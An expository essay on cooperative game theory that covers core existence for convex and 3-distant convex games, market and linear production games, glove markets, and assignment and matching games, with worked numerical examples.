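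If a player would gain by moving ahead of another in the arrival order, the marginal vector is outside the core, because it pays the coalition of that player and everyone who arrived before the overtaken player less than the coalition can earn. The converse holds because a player's contribution can fall only when the coalition grows by exactly one player. If the marginal vector underpays any coalition, it underpays one that omits only one player, h, of those who arrive before its last member. That coalition and the group formed when h arrives violate convexity, so each must contain exactly one player the other lacks. The coalition therefore has exactly one member who arrives after h, and that member would add more by moving ahead of h.

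Bando and colleagues use the test to build a suitable order, starting from the last player. They choose any player z to arrive last, then pick two candidates for the place before z. If z would add more by swapping places with a candidate, then the coalition without z and the coalition without that candidate violate convexity. The coalition without z can take part in only one violation, so at least one of the candidates can safely go next to last. Repeating this step fills the places back to the first three, where a slightly more careful choice ensures that the first two players do not lose by forming a coalition. Each step needs only a few coalition values, so the number needed grows in proportion to the number of players. For 20 players, a few dozen of the more than one million coalition values are enough.

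In the earlier example of incompatible standards, a cost of 4 leaves the design firm and the manufacturer with −3 if they work without the systems integrator. Convexity fails only for these two firms on their own, so the game is 2/3-convex. If the design firm arrives first and the manufacturer second, the manufacturer receives −3 and the integrator 4. The manufacturer would do better alone, so this marginal vector is not in the core. If the integrator arrives second and the manufacturer third, the manufacturer receives 1, the others receive 0, and no coalition can do better. The Shapley value is outside the core because it averages over all six orders, including the two in which the incompatible firms both arrive before the integrator.

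This game is therefore not average convex. Conversely, Slikker's four-player game is average convex but not 2/3-convex, because the pair 34 violates convexity with both 14 and 23. The game with two contractors and a client is 2/3-convex but not permutationally convex. Bando and colleagues prove that a 2/3-convex game is permutationally convex if every pair of players earns at least as much together as apart.

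They also apply 2/3-convexity to a rule of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe called "consensus minus two". Under this rule, two states in a dispute cannot veto a decision that directs them to seek conciliation, but every other state can. Suppose the decision is worth 5 if all states support it, 4 if one disputant objects and 1 if both do. Once all the other states support it, the first disputant to join adds 3 and the second adds only 1, so the game is not convex. This is the only violation of convexity, however many states take part. If the states join one at a time and each receives the value it adds, an order that ends with a non-disputant followed by a disputant gives them 4 and 1 respectively, which is a core allocation.

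### A single inequality

Another condition allows a coalition to take part in several violations, as long as they all involve swaps. Mizutani calls it 3-distant convexity because the convexity inequality must hold whenever at least three players belong to exactly one of S and T. Equivalently, a player's contribution may fall when a coalition grows by one player but not when it grows by two or more.

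Every superadditive three-player game is 3-distant convex, including the majority game, so the core can now be empty. But Bando and colleagues, in their companion paper of November 2026, show that one inequality is enough to find out. If the grand coalition earns at least what the players earn singly, the core of a 3-distant convex game is nonempty exactly when

v(N) ≥ (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of v(N∖{i}) over all players i.

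The inequality holds exactly when the players' ceilings, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), add up to at least v(N). This condition is necessary for a nonempty core in any game, since no core allocation gives a player more than their ceiling. The new result is that it is also sufficient here. For the three firms, it is c ≥ 75, as found earlier.

In other games, the inequality can hold while the core is empty. In the earlier four-player game with v(N) = 110, three of the three-player coalitions earn 60 each and the fourth earns 90. The right-hand side is 270/3 = 90, so the inequality holds, but the collection {12, 13, 14, 234} earns 120, which exceeds v(N), so the core is empty. The coalitions 12 and 234 violate convexity although they differ by three players.

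The proof starts with balancing weights that maximize the total worth and rearranges them without lowering it. If S and T both have positive weight, neither contains the other, and they differ by at least three players, the proof subtracts the smaller of their weights from both and adds it to the weights of S ∪ T and S ∩ T. This step, called uncrossing, preserves the total weight of the coalitions containing each player, and by 3-distant convexity it does not lower the total worth. Each step reduces the sum of weight × members × non-members over all coalitions, so some maximizing weights allow no further step. Any two coalitions with positive weight then either are nested or differ by swapping one player for another.

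Now suppose one of these coalitions, X, has at least two members and at least two outsiders. Consider the share of X's members, and the share of its outsiders, who belong to another coalition with positive weight:

| Other coalition | Share of X's members in it | Share of X's outsiders in it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains X | All | At most all |
| Lies inside X | Some | None |
| Differs from X by a swap | All but one, so at least half | One, so at most half |

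The other coalitions therefore use at least as much time per player from X's members as from players outside X. But the members have given some of their time to X, so they have less left for other coalitions than the outsiders do. This is a contradiction, so no such X exists.

The only coalitions left are single players, the grand coalition and the coalitions that omit one player. A single player can merge with the coalition that omits that player, or all the single players can merge at once, without lowering the total weighted value. Among the remaining coalitions, those that omit one player must all have the same weight, because the weights of the coalitions containing each player must sum to 1. Therefore, apart from the grand coalition, the only balanced collection that needs checking is the one in which every coalition of n − 1 players has weight 1/(n − 1).

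### Communication costs and mergers

Violations of convexity between similar coalitions arise naturally when cooperation has a fixed cost. Suppose every coalition of two or more members in a convex game with at least three players must pay a fee f for communication. Two players who gain little from each other may then do better apart, so the game may stop being convex or even superadditive. If at least one of two coalitions has two or more members, the fee lowers their combined worth by at least as much as it lowers the combined worth of their union and intersection, so the convexity inequality still holds. Violations are therefore possible only between two single players, and the game is 3-distant convex.

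The single inequality then holds automatically, because the grand coalition pays the fee once, while the n coalitions of n − 1 players, each with weight 1/(n − 1), pay it n/(n − 1) times in total. The core is therefore nonempty as long as the players still earn at least as much together as they would alone.

Bando and colleagues also study mergers between firms that compete on price with similar but not identical products. A coalition's value is the profit it can guarantee if the outsiders set the prices that hurt it most. Lardon proved in 2020 that this game is convex when merging brings no cost savings. If merging cuts unit costs, the game may not be convex, because the saving begins when two firms merge and adding a third may increase it only slightly.

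In a four-firm example with a unit cost of 2 before any merger, the game remains convex if merging saves up to about 0.80 per unit, and 3-distant convex if it saves up to about 1.68. With a saving of 1, the model's formulas give contributions of 0.92, 4.70, 4.39 and 5.99 for successive firms. The third firm adds less than the second, but every firm adds more than any firm that arrived at least two places earlier.

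The single inequality is not really needed in this application, because an equal split is in the core whatever the savings. Here, 3-distant convexity is useful because it provides a method for finding core allocations that, unlike an equal split, reflect which firms save most by merging.

### Core allocations that no order produces

The conditions take effect at different totals in the three-firm game:

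| From | Property | Marginal vectors in the core |
|---|---|---|
| c = 60 | Superadditive and 3-distant convex | 0 of 6 |
| c = 75 | Nonempty core | 0 of 6 |
| c = 82.5 | Shapley value in the core | 0 of 6 |
| c = 90 | Permutationally convex | 2 of 6 |
| c = 100 | 2/3-convex | 4 of 6 |
| c = 105 | Average convex | 4 of 6 |
| c = 110 | Convex | 6 of 6 |

When c is between 75 and 90, the core is nonempty but contains no marginal vector, so trying different orders of arrival cannot find a core allocation. Every marginal vector gives 0 to the firm that arrives first, and the other two cannot share c without at least one exceeding its ceiling. The two highest ceilings sum to (c − 40) + (c − 50) = 2c − 90, which is less than c when c is below 90.

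Bando and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a core allocation for any 3-distant convex game with a nonempty core, in a number of steps that grows with n². It adds players one at a time and corrects the payoffs as it goes. At c = 80, it can start from the marginal vector (0, 60, 20). The ceilings are 40, 30 and 20, so firm 2 has 30 too much. Moving this 30 to firm 1, which is below its ceiling, gives (30, 30, 20). The pairs then receive 60, 50 and 50, compared with the 60, 50 and 40 they could earn on their own.

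For c up to 90, there is also a direct formula for a core allocation when one exists. In this range, each firm adds no more by joining a pair than by joining either member alone, which is the opposite of convexity. According to Bando and colleagues, Leng and co-authors found in 2021 that the same single inequality determines whether games of this type have a core allocation. If it holds, paying each player their ceiling minus an equal share of the amount by which the ceilings exceed v(N) gives a core allocation. At c = 80, the ceilings add up to 90, so each firm gives up 10/3 and the payoffs are about (36.7, 26.7, 16.7). Bahel, Trudeau and Wang study "preconvex" games, which can combine the two patterns, with contributions that fall as a group grows to some critical size and rise beyond it. These games can also have an empty core, but not if contributions at the critical size meet a condition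 that the paper gives.

The game with four taxi passengers is 3-distant convex, since successive passengers add £5, £10, £5 and £10. Any three passengers gain £20, so the single inequality requires the four to have at least £80/3, or about £26.67, and they have £30. Any three of them, taken as a game of their own, have an empty core because they are £2.50 short. The algorithm therefore treats the first three as if they had £22.50, which gives them £7.50 each, and takes the missing £2.50 from the £10 that the fourth passenger adds. This leaves £7.50 for the fourth passenger, so the result is the equal split. With five passengers, the game is no longer 3-distant convex, because the fifth adds £5, less than the £10 the second added.

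## Markets and joint production

With five passengers, the taxi game has no core allocation because passengers can hire only whole taxis. If they could hire half a taxi for half the fare, every group would gain £7.50 a head and an equal split would be stable. Divisibility also guarantees a core allocation when people trade goods or pool resources for production, whether or not the game is convex.

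### Trade within a coalition

Shapley and Shubik model a market as a set of traders who each start with a bundle of divisible goods and can pay one another in money. Trader i starts with bundle ei and values any bundle z at ui(z), measured in money. Each ui is continuous and concave. Concavity means that the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. With a single good, this means each extra unit adds no more value than the one before.

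A coalition can redistribute its own goods among its members, so its value is

v(S) = the maximum of the sum of ui(zi) over the members of S, where the bundles zi add up to the members' starting bundles.

Payments between members cancel out and do not affect the total. A game that arises in this way is a market game.

Suppose trader 1 owns six sacks of coffee and traders 2 and 3 own none. To each of them, a first sack is worth 30, a second 20, a third 10 and any further sack nothing. Part of a sack is worth the same fraction of that sack's value. Trader 1 alone can use three sacks and earns 60. Traders 1 and 2 take three sacks each and earn 120 together, as do traders 1 and 3. All three traders together take two sacks each and earn 150, and coalitions without trader 1 earn 0. The game is not convex, because trader 2 adds 60 by joining trader 1 alone but only 30 by joining traders 1 and 3.

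### Competitive prices

Shapley and Shubik's first proof that every market game has a core allocation uses prices. Let p be a list of prices, one per good, at which the traders' preferred purchases and sales exactly balance. Economists call such prices competitive. If trader i chooses the bundle zi at these prices, i's payoff is

xi = ui(zi) + p·(ei − zi).

The last term is what i receives for goods sold minus what i pays for goods bought.

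Now suppose a coalition S trades only among its own members, and its best arrangement gives member i the bundle yi. At prices p, trader i could have chosen yi but preferred zi, so

xi ≥ ui(yi) + p·(ei − yi).

Summing this inequality over the members of S gives x(S) ≥ v(S), because the bundles yi add up to the members' starting bundles and the price terms cancel. For the grand coalition, the price terms in the payoffs also cancel, so x(N) is the total value of the chosen bundles and cannot exceed v(N). The payoffs therefore add up to exactly v(N) and form a core allocation.

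At a price of 15 per sack, every coffee trader wants two sacks, because the second is worth 20 and the third only 10. Trader 1 keeps two sacks worth 50 in total and sells four for 60. Traders 2 and 3 each pay 30 for coffee worth 50. The payoffs are (110, 20, 20), and traders 1 and 2 together receive 130, more than the 120 they could earn without trader 3.

Competitive prices exist because the most that the traders can gain from their goods is a concave function of the total supply. A flat surface can therefore touch the function's graph at the actual supply without going below the graph anywhere, and the slopes of that surface are the prices. In the coffee market, a seventh sack would increase the total gain by 10 and losing the sixth would reduce it by 20, so any price from 10 to 20 works. These prices give trader 1 between 90 and 130. The core is larger. It contains every division that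 gives traders 2 and 3 between 0 and 30 each, so trader 1 can receive as much as 150.

### Averaging the bundles

The second proof shows directly that the game is balanced. Take any balanced collection with weights λ(S), and let yi(S) be the bundle that trader i would get if S traded alone. Give each trader the weighted average of these bundles:

zi = the sum of λ(S)yi(S) over the coalitions containing i.

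The grand coalition has enough goods to do this, because each trader's starting bundle enters the total with weights that add up to 1. By concavity, ui(zi) is at least the weighted average of what the separate bundles are worth to i. Adding over all traders gives

the sum of λ(S)v(S) ≤ the sum of ui(zi) ≤ v(N).

The game is therefore balanced, and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem supplies a core allocation.

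When each of the three pairs of coffee traders has weight 1/2, the average bundles are 3 sacks for trader 1 and 1.5 sacks for each of the others. These bundles are worth 60 + 40 + 40 = 140, which is more than the pairs' weighted total of 120 and less than the 150 that the grand coalition can earn.

The traders could not fit these three half-time meetings into one day, but they can trade directly to the average of the bundles the meetings would have given them. This works if the goods are divisible and an average bundle is worth at least the average of the bundles' values. Taxis don't meet these conditions, because a shared taxi can't be split into taxis for one person at half the fare.

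### Total balancedness

Any group of traders in a market forms a smaller market, so it has its own core allocation. Shapley and Shubik call a game totally balanced if the game restricted to any coalition is balanced. Every market game is therefore totally balanced. Convex games are also totally balanced. Perry and Reny's bargaining model requires this property.

A balanced game need not be totally balanced. Shapley and Shubik give a four-player example in which single players earn 0, any three players earn 1 and all four earn 2. The pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 1, and the pairs that include player 4 earn 0. The allocation (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is in the core. But players 1, 2 and 3 on their own play the majority game, which has an empty core. No market can produce these values, because any three traders in a market have a core allocation when they trade only among themselves. The game with four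 taxi passengers is not totally balanced either, because the game restricted to any three of them has an empty core.

### Players' time as a commodity

Total balancedness is also sufficient for a game to be a market game. To prove it, Shapley and Shubik turn the game itself into a market, which they call its direct market. The goods are the players' own time, and each player starts with one unit of it. A bundle t = (t1, ..., tn) contains an amount ti of each player i's time. Everyone has the same utility function:

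u(t) = the maximum of the sum of λ(S)v(S), where for each player i the nonnegative weights of the coalitions containing i add up to ti.

This is the most the bundle's owner can earn by dividing the time in it among coalitions. In the three-firm game at c = 80, a bundle with all of firm 1's and firm 2's time and half of firm 3's is worth 70. The best plan runs the grand coalition for half the time, which earns 40, and the coalition of firms 1 and 2 for the other half, which earns 30.

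The function u meets the requirements for a market. It is continuous, and doubling everyone's time doubles the earnings. Two bundles together earn at least the sum of what they earn separately, because their owner can carry out the plans for both at once. Applying this to half of one bundle and half of another shows that u is concave.

In this market, a coalition R has one unit of each member's time. Dividing that time among the members cannot earn more than using it all in one place, so R earns u at that bundle. This value is the largest weighted sum of coalition values over the balanced collections of R. If the game restricted to R is balanced, the largest sum is v(R). In a totally balanced game this is true for every R, so the direct market reproduces the original game. Market games and totally balanced games are therefore the same class.

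If a game is not totally balanced, its direct market produces a different game, the cover, in which some coalitions are worth more. In the four-player example, the coalition 123 rises from 1 to 3/2 and all other coalitions keep their values. The core stays the same because any allocation that gives the pairs 12, 13 and 23 at least what they are worth gives those three players at least 3/2 in total. For any balanced game, the cover has the same core and the same stable sets as the original.

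Shapley and Shubik began by asking whether strange games, such as Lucas's game with no stable set, could arise in an economy. Lucas's game has a core allocation, so they could turn it into a market with ten traders and ten goods that also has no stable set. They called this answer "bad news" because such a market looks no different from an ordinary one.

### Different markets behind one game

Several other economic models turn out to describe the same games. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, assemble the results for games without negative values. In one of these models, traders own parts of several kinds, and each finished product needs one part of every kind. The three-firm game at c = 80 can take this form. Suppose a lamp sells for 1 and needs one base, one bulb, one shade and one plug:

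| Part | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Bulbs | 0 | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Shades | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Plugs | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

Each firm lacks one part, so it earns nothing alone. Firms 1 and 2 can make 60 lamps, firms 1 and 3 can make 50, firms 2 and 3 can make 40, and all three can make 80. Only the bases run out, so the competitive price of a base is 1 and the price of every other part is 0. At these prices, firms 1, 2 and 3 receive 30, 30 and 20, respectively.

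If the firms instead hold 40, 25 and 15 bases, every coalition can make as many lamps as before, so the game is the same, but the competitive payoffs become (40, 25, 15). Any core allocation at c = 80 could appear in the first row of the table.

Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, prove that for every core allocation of a market game, some market generates the game and has that allocation as its only competitive outcome. In the direct market, every core allocation is competitive, with the payoffs serving as prices for the players' time. At those prices no coalition's activity makes a profit, because x(S) ≥ v(S), and the grand coalition's activity breaks even. The coalition values show what each group can earn but not who owns what, so they cannot determine which core allocation competitive prices would produce.

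### Resource prices in joint production

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, found a practical way to calculate one core allocation when players pool resources. Each player owns stocks of some resources. Every coalition can use the same recipes, which turn fixed amounts of resources into products that sell at fixed prices, in any quantity. Solving a linear program gives v(S), the highest revenue that coalition S can earn from its combined stocks.

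The dual program for the grand coalition looks for resource prices:

minimise the total value of all the players' resources
subject to no price being negative, and the resources in one unit of each product being worth at least what that unit sells for.

Owen's allocation pays each player the value of their own resources at the optimal prices. At these prices, whatever a coalition S makes on its own sells for no more than the value of the resources it uses, and S cannot use more than it has. Its revenue is therefore at most the value of its resources, which is x(S). By strong duality, the value of all the resources equals v(N), so the payoffs sum to v(N) and the allocation is in the core. Computing it requires solving only one linear program, the one for the grand coalition.

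For example, suppose a product sells for 10 and needs one unit each of resources A and B. Player 1 holds three units of A, and players 2 and 3 hold one unit of B each. Together they can make two units and earn 20. Player 1 and either of the others can earn 10, and no other coalition earns anything. The dual program minimises 3pA + 2pB subject to pA + pB ≥ 10. Its solution is pA = 0 and pB = 10, which gives the allocation (0, 10, 10).

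The allocation (20, 0, 0) is also in the core, because players 2 and 3 can make nothing without A. The core contains every division of the 20 that gives players 2 and 3 between 0 and 10 each. The dual prices give the division that is worst for player 1. Player 1 holds one more unit of A than the players can use, and because a spare unit adds no revenue, the price of A is zero. Player 1 would be better off destroying two units, because B would then be the surplus resource and player 1 would receive all the revenue, even though it would fall to 10.

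Perea, Puerto and Fernández (2012), in *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes*, point out this incentive and regard the zero payoff as unfair. In their example, player 2 owns the entire stock of two resources that every product requires, but has one unit more of each than the best plan uses. Owen's method gives (3, 0, 1), although the others could produce nothing without player 2. The core also contains (0, 4, 0), which gives player 2 the entire payoff. For games in which each player has their own linear program, *Shapley inspired solutions to linear programming based N-Person cooperative games* (2026) proposes a core allocation that also reflects technology and product prices, because Owen's depends only on the players' resources.

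### More players of each kind

Under Owen's prices, player 1 is paid like one small seller among many, although it is the only source of A. The prices become more convincing as the number of owners grows. Suppose a copy of each player joins, so that two players own three units of A each, four own one unit of B each, and the total is 40. Any owner of A and any owner of B can earn 10 together, and the other four players can earn 30. In a core allocation, each such pair must therefore receive at least 10 and at most 40 − 30 = 10. If one owner of B receives b, every owner of A receives 10 − b, so every owner of B receives b. Then 2(10 − b) + 4b = 40, so b = 10. With just two owners of A competing, the core shrinks to the single allocation given by the dual prices.

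Apartsin and Holzman explain that Owen proved a finite number of copies is enough under a certain condition. In a market like this one, the condition requires a single scarcest resource. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* (Samet and Zemel, 1984) gives the exact condition for linear programming games.

Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf had proved a more general result in 1963. If enough copies of every trader join an exchange economy, some coalition can improve on any allocation that is not competitive. Serrano sees this as an answer to the old problem that the theory of competitive prices does not explain where those prices come from. Léon Walras imagined an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply meets demand, but in a large market, freely formed coalitions can take the auctioneer's place.

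### Sharing a solar plant

*From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) applies Owen's method to three data-centre operators that build a solar plant together. Solar power is worth most when the operators use it themselves, because it replaces grid electricity and earns a subsidy, whereas they have to sell any excess at a low price. Each operator therefore contributes its demand for electricity in each hour.

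A coalition chooses how large a plant to build and how much of its output to use in each hour. Use in any hour cannot exceed the members' combined demand or the plant's output. Only demand differs between coalitions, so this is a linear production game with demand as the resource. The dual program gives a price for each hour, equal to the value of one more unit of demand. An operator's payoff is the sum, over all hours, of its demand multiplied by that hour's price.

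The example uses American cost data and assumes a 20-year plant life. Grid electricity costs 9 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the time of day, and the operators can sell excess power for 4 cents. With a subsidy of 4 cents for power they use themselves, the operators together gain $30.113 million. The hourly prices divide this gain into $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million.

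Acting separately, the operators would gain $30.102 million in total, so cooperation adds only about $11,000, or less than 0.04 percent. Every core allocation must therefore pay each operator within about $11,000 of what it could earn alone. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the operators' similar patterns of demand, and expect a larger gain when busy hours differ. The example shows that the method is easy to use, but these three operators have little reason to share a plant. The subsidy has a larger effect on the plant's capacity. With the subsidy, the group builds 4.7 percent more capacity than the three would separately, and without it the group builds slightly less.

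### The glove market

Scarcity has an extreme effect in a market for gloves. Shapley (1958), in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*, studied a game with two groups of players, in which a coalition earns 1 for every pair it can form with one member from each group. In the usual illustration, each player in one group has a left glove, each player in the other has a right glove, and an unpaired glove is worthless.

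Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left glove and player 3 owns a right glove. Player 3 can earn 1 with either of the others, so a core allocation must give the remaining player nothing. The only core allocation is therefore (0, 0, 1). Player 3 is a veto player, and the competitive price of a left glove is zero because there is one too many.

The result is the same with 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right gloves. Any owner of a left glove could leave without reducing the total of 1,000, so each of them receives 0. Each owner of a right glove can form a pair with any of them, and so receives at least 1. The core therefore gives the whole 1,000 to the owners of right gloves. With two more right gloves, the owners of left gloves get everything. With equal numbers, the core contains every division in which all the left gloves have one price, all the right gloves have another, and the two prices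 add to 1.

This looks unfair and out of proportion to the difference between the two sides. The Shapley value changes much less. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right gloves, it gives each owner of a left glove about 0.49 and each owner of a right glove about 0.51. When players arrive in random order, a newcomer completes a pair if the players already there have more gloves of the other kind than of the newcomer's kind, which happens almost equally often for both kinds.

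Michael Maschler argued that the larger side of a market can still have bargaining power. In his example, which Apartsin and Holzman discuss, two traders own two left gloves each and three traders own one right glove each. There are four left gloves for three right ones, and the only core allocation is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which gives the owners of left gloves nothing. But both of them are needed to make three pairs, because either one alone has only enough left gloves for two. A trader whose withdrawal would reduce the group's income by a third is unlikely to settle for nothing.

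Maschler preferred the bargaining set, which rules out an allocation only if there is an objection to it that no counter-objection can answer. In this example, the bargaining set contains every allocation on the line from the core allocation to (3/2, 3/2, 0, 0, 0). Apartsin and Holzman made r copies of every trader and looked at allocations that treat identical traders alike. When r is odd, all the allocations from the original line remain in the bargaining set, but when r is even, only the core allocation does. It's hard to see why a market with 2,000 owners of left gloves and 3,000 of right gloves should work so differently from one with 2,002 and 3,003.

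Perea and colleagues propose that players discard surplus resources before calculating prices. Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left glove and player 3 owns the only right glove. Setting aside player 2's glove could produce the allocation (1/2, 0, 1/2). This allocation is outside the core because player 2 could offer to work with player 3 for less than 1/2. Perea and colleagues accept that their solution must sometimes lie outside the core, because in some games every core allocation gives nothing to a player whose resources an optimal plan uses.

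### Bargaining power and desert

The usual reply to the fairness objection is that the core measures bargaining power, not desert. This follows from Serrano's distinction between the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a recommendation. Owners of left gloves receive nothing because they compete with one another for partners, and an owner without a partner will always accept a little less than an owner who has one. The core allocation reflects this competition and doesn't imply that the owners of right gloves deserve their gains. Anyone who thinks the result is unjust can tax it or choose another rule.

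The reply also explains why ownership matters. If Maschler's two owners of left gloves merged into a single firm, they could no longer undercut each other. Although the gloves would be the same, the core would then contain every division that gives each owner of a right glove between 0 and 1, so the firm could receive anything from 0 to 3. An agreement between separate owners is less secure, because each can gain by breaking it, and the core assumes that they are free to do so. Shapley found that stable sets leave more room for collusion than the core does. When one kind of glove is in surplus, every stable set is a curve from the core allocation to a division that gives everything to the larger side.

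I think the reply answers the charge of unfairness but leaves a problem with the prediction. Suppose the two sides share the proceeds equally. With two left gloves and one right glove, the payoffs are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so a left-glove owner and a right-glove owner are strongly tempted to leave together and raise their total from 0.75 to 1. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right gloves, such a pair already receives about 0.9995. If a pair of gloves sells for £10, the two owners gain only half a penny between them by leaving. As with the 101 taxi passengers, a little inconvenience could keep the equal division in place.

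## Matching, networks and the difficulty of checking

In the glove market, counting the gloves on each side is enough to find the core. No such shortcut exists for a game that is just a list of coalition values. With n players there are 2^n − 1 coalition inequalities to check, so each new player roughly doubles the work. Thirty players form about a billion coalitions, and sixty form more than 10^18.

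The balancedness test is far longer still when written out as a list of inequalities, even though it needs only the minimal balanced collections. In 1965 Bezalel Peleg described how to build the collections for n + 1 players from those for n. Apparently nobody programmed the method until Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability*, used it to generate every collection for up to seven players. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, give the counts, which include {N} itself:

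| Players | Coalitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

The step from two players to three shows how Peleg's method works. Two players have the collections {12} and {1, 2}. Player 3 can join a coalition of weight 1, which gives {123}, {13, 2} and {1, 23}, or stay alone, which gives {12, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Averaging the two original collections gives 12, 1 and 2 a weight of 1/2 each, so the coalitions containing player 1 have total weight 1, as do those containing player 2. Player 3 can then join both single players, which gives the sixth collection, {12, 13, 23}. Larger games also need a step that splits one coalition's weight between a copy with the new player and a copy without.

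The collections depend only on the number of players, so one list works for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues found that checking properties of games against a stored list was faster than solving linear programs. But the method becomes too slow beyond seven players, and the exact number of collections for eight players is unknown.

For large n, the number of minimal balanced collections is close to

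2^(n² − n + 1)/n!.

Garcia-Segador and three co-authors reached this formula in January 2026, in *On the closest balanced game*, and Bludov and Zuev reached it independently. The formula can be explained by writing a collection of n coalitions as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each player and a column for each coalition. There are 2^(n²) such tables. When n is large, almost every table has exactly one list of weights that gives each player a total of 1, all of them nonzero, though some may be negative. Replacing a coalition with its complement changes the signs of some weights. Of the 2^n tables that such replacements can produce, exactly two have only positive weights. The share of tables that describe minimal balanced collections is therefore about 2/2^n. Each collection appears n! times, once for every order of its columns, and collections with fewer than n coalitions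 are too rare to matter.

At 20 players the formula gives about 2 × 10^96 collections, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adding a 21st player would double the number of coalitions but multiply the collections by about 50 billion. The formula is less accurate for small games, and at seven players it gives 13 times the true count.

The linear program behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem finds the decisive collection without working through such a list, but it still has a constraint for every coalition. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, point out that if the input lists all 2^n − 1 values, even a method that reads every one of them is fast relative to the length of its input. The harder and more useful question is what one can do with a short description that determines all the coalition values, such as a road map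 or a table of what each pair can earn.

### Buyers and sellers

Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The Assignment Game I*, study a housing market in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. A buyer and a seller together earn the buyer's value for the house minus the seller's, or 0 if the seller values it more. A larger coalition's value is the highest total it can earn by pairing its buyers with its sellers. The glove market is the special case in which every buyer-seller pair earns 1.

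Suppose two buyers and two sellers have these pair values:

| | Seller a | Seller b |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Buyer 2 | 6 | 4 |

Pairing buyer 1 with seller a and buyer 2 with seller b earns 12, and the other pairing earns 11, so v(N) = 12. The four players can form 15 coalitions, but an allocation of the 12 is in the core if each of the four buyer-seller pairs gets at least its value and nobody gets less than 0. A larger coalition earns the sum of what some separate pairs within it earn, so it also gets at least its value under these conditions.

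Payoffs of 4 to buyer 1, 2 to buyer 2, 4 to seller a and 2 to seller b pass this test. Buyer 1 and seller a together receive 8, buyer 1 and seller b receive 6, buyer 2 and seller a receive 6, and buyer 2 and seller b receive 4.

In every core allocation, buyer 1 and seller a share exactly 8, and buyer 2 and seller b share exactly 4, so no money passes to third parties. The constraints from the other two pairs mean that buyer 1 must receive at least 1 and at most 2 more than buyer 2. The best core allocation for both buyers gives them 6 and 4 and leaves the sellers with 2 and 0. The best one for both sellers gives them 7 and 4 and leaves the buyers with 1 and 0.

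Linear programming duality explains why this core is nonempty. Convexity cannot, because buyer 2 adds 6 by joining seller a alone but nothing by joining seller a and buyer 1, who wants the same house. Suppose pairs could work part-time, with each person giving at most one unit of time in total. The most they could earn is the optimal value of a linear program. The dual program is to find the smallest total payment that gives every pair at least its value and nobody less than 0. The two optimal values are equal, so if part-time work earns no more than full-time pairs can, the smallest total payment is v(N), and the solutions of the dual are exactly the core allocations.

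Part-time work never helps in a two-sided market. If all four pairs in the example work half the time, they earn 11.5. Shifting time from 1b and 2a to 1a and 2b raises earnings to 12 without changing the total time each person works. Any loop of part-time pairs alternates between buyers and sellers, so it contains an even number of pairs. We can then move time from every second pair to the pairs between them, in whichever direction does not lower earnings, until one pair stops or becomes full-time. An open chain of part-time pairs allows the same shift, because the people at its two ends have time to spare. Repeating these shifts removes all part-time work without reducing total earnings.

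The dual solutions also give house prices. Suppose seller a would not sell for less than 100 and seller b would not sell for less than 80. Buyer 1 values the houses at 108 and 85, and buyer 2 values them at 106 and 84, which gives the pair values in the table. For the sellers to gain 4 and 2, the prices must be 104 and 82. Buyer 1 then gains 4 from house a and only 3 from house b, so chooses house a. Buyer 2 gains 2 from either house and can take house b. Shapley and Shubik show that such ties can always be settled without promising one house to two buyers.

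With 20 buyers and 20 sellers, there are 400 buyer-seller pairs and more than a trillion coalitions. Finding the core can therefore take less work than calculating the coalition values that define it.

### When fractions would earn more

The same reasoning applies beyond buyers and sellers. In a packing game, there is a list of projects, each with a fixed team and a fixed value. A coalition can carry out any projects whose teams lie inside it, provided that no player works on two of them. Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi (1997), in *Optimization Games on Graphs*, prove that the core of this game is nonempty exactly when the grand coalition could not earn more by carrying out fractions of projects. They published the journal version in 1999 as *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games*, and Vazirani (2022), in *New Characterizations of Core Imputations of Matching and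 b-Matching Games*, describes it as building on the result for the assignment game.

The proof is short. An allocation with no negative payoffs is in the core if every project's team receives at least the project's value, since a coalition's earnings come from separate projects. By duality, the smallest total that gives every team enough equals the most the players could earn if they could carry out fractions of projects. They can divide only what whole projects earn, so they can give every team enough exactly when whole projects can earn as much as fractional ones.

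The smallest matching game with an empty core has three people, any two of whom can form a pair and earn 1. Only one pair can form at a time, so the group earns 1, but if each of the three pairs could form for half the time, they would earn 3/2 in total. This is the majority game. The pairs form a loop with an odd number of pairs, so it is impossible to shift time from every second pair to the ones between. The same problem arises with the three taxi passengers.

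An odd loop does no harm if everyone can find a partner anyway. Add a fourth person who can pair only with player 1. Players 1 and 4 form one pair and players 2 and 3 another, and paying everyone 1/2 is a core allocation. Deng and colleagues describe all the matching games of this kind that have a core allocation. The players must divide into two parts:

- In one part, some key players belong to every possible pair, and there are only as many of them as there are pairs in the best matching.
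- In the other part, everyone can have a partner at once.

Every possible pair with one member from each part includes a key player. So if each key player gets 1, the others in their part get 0, and everyone in the other part gets 1/2, every possible pair gets at least 1 in total.

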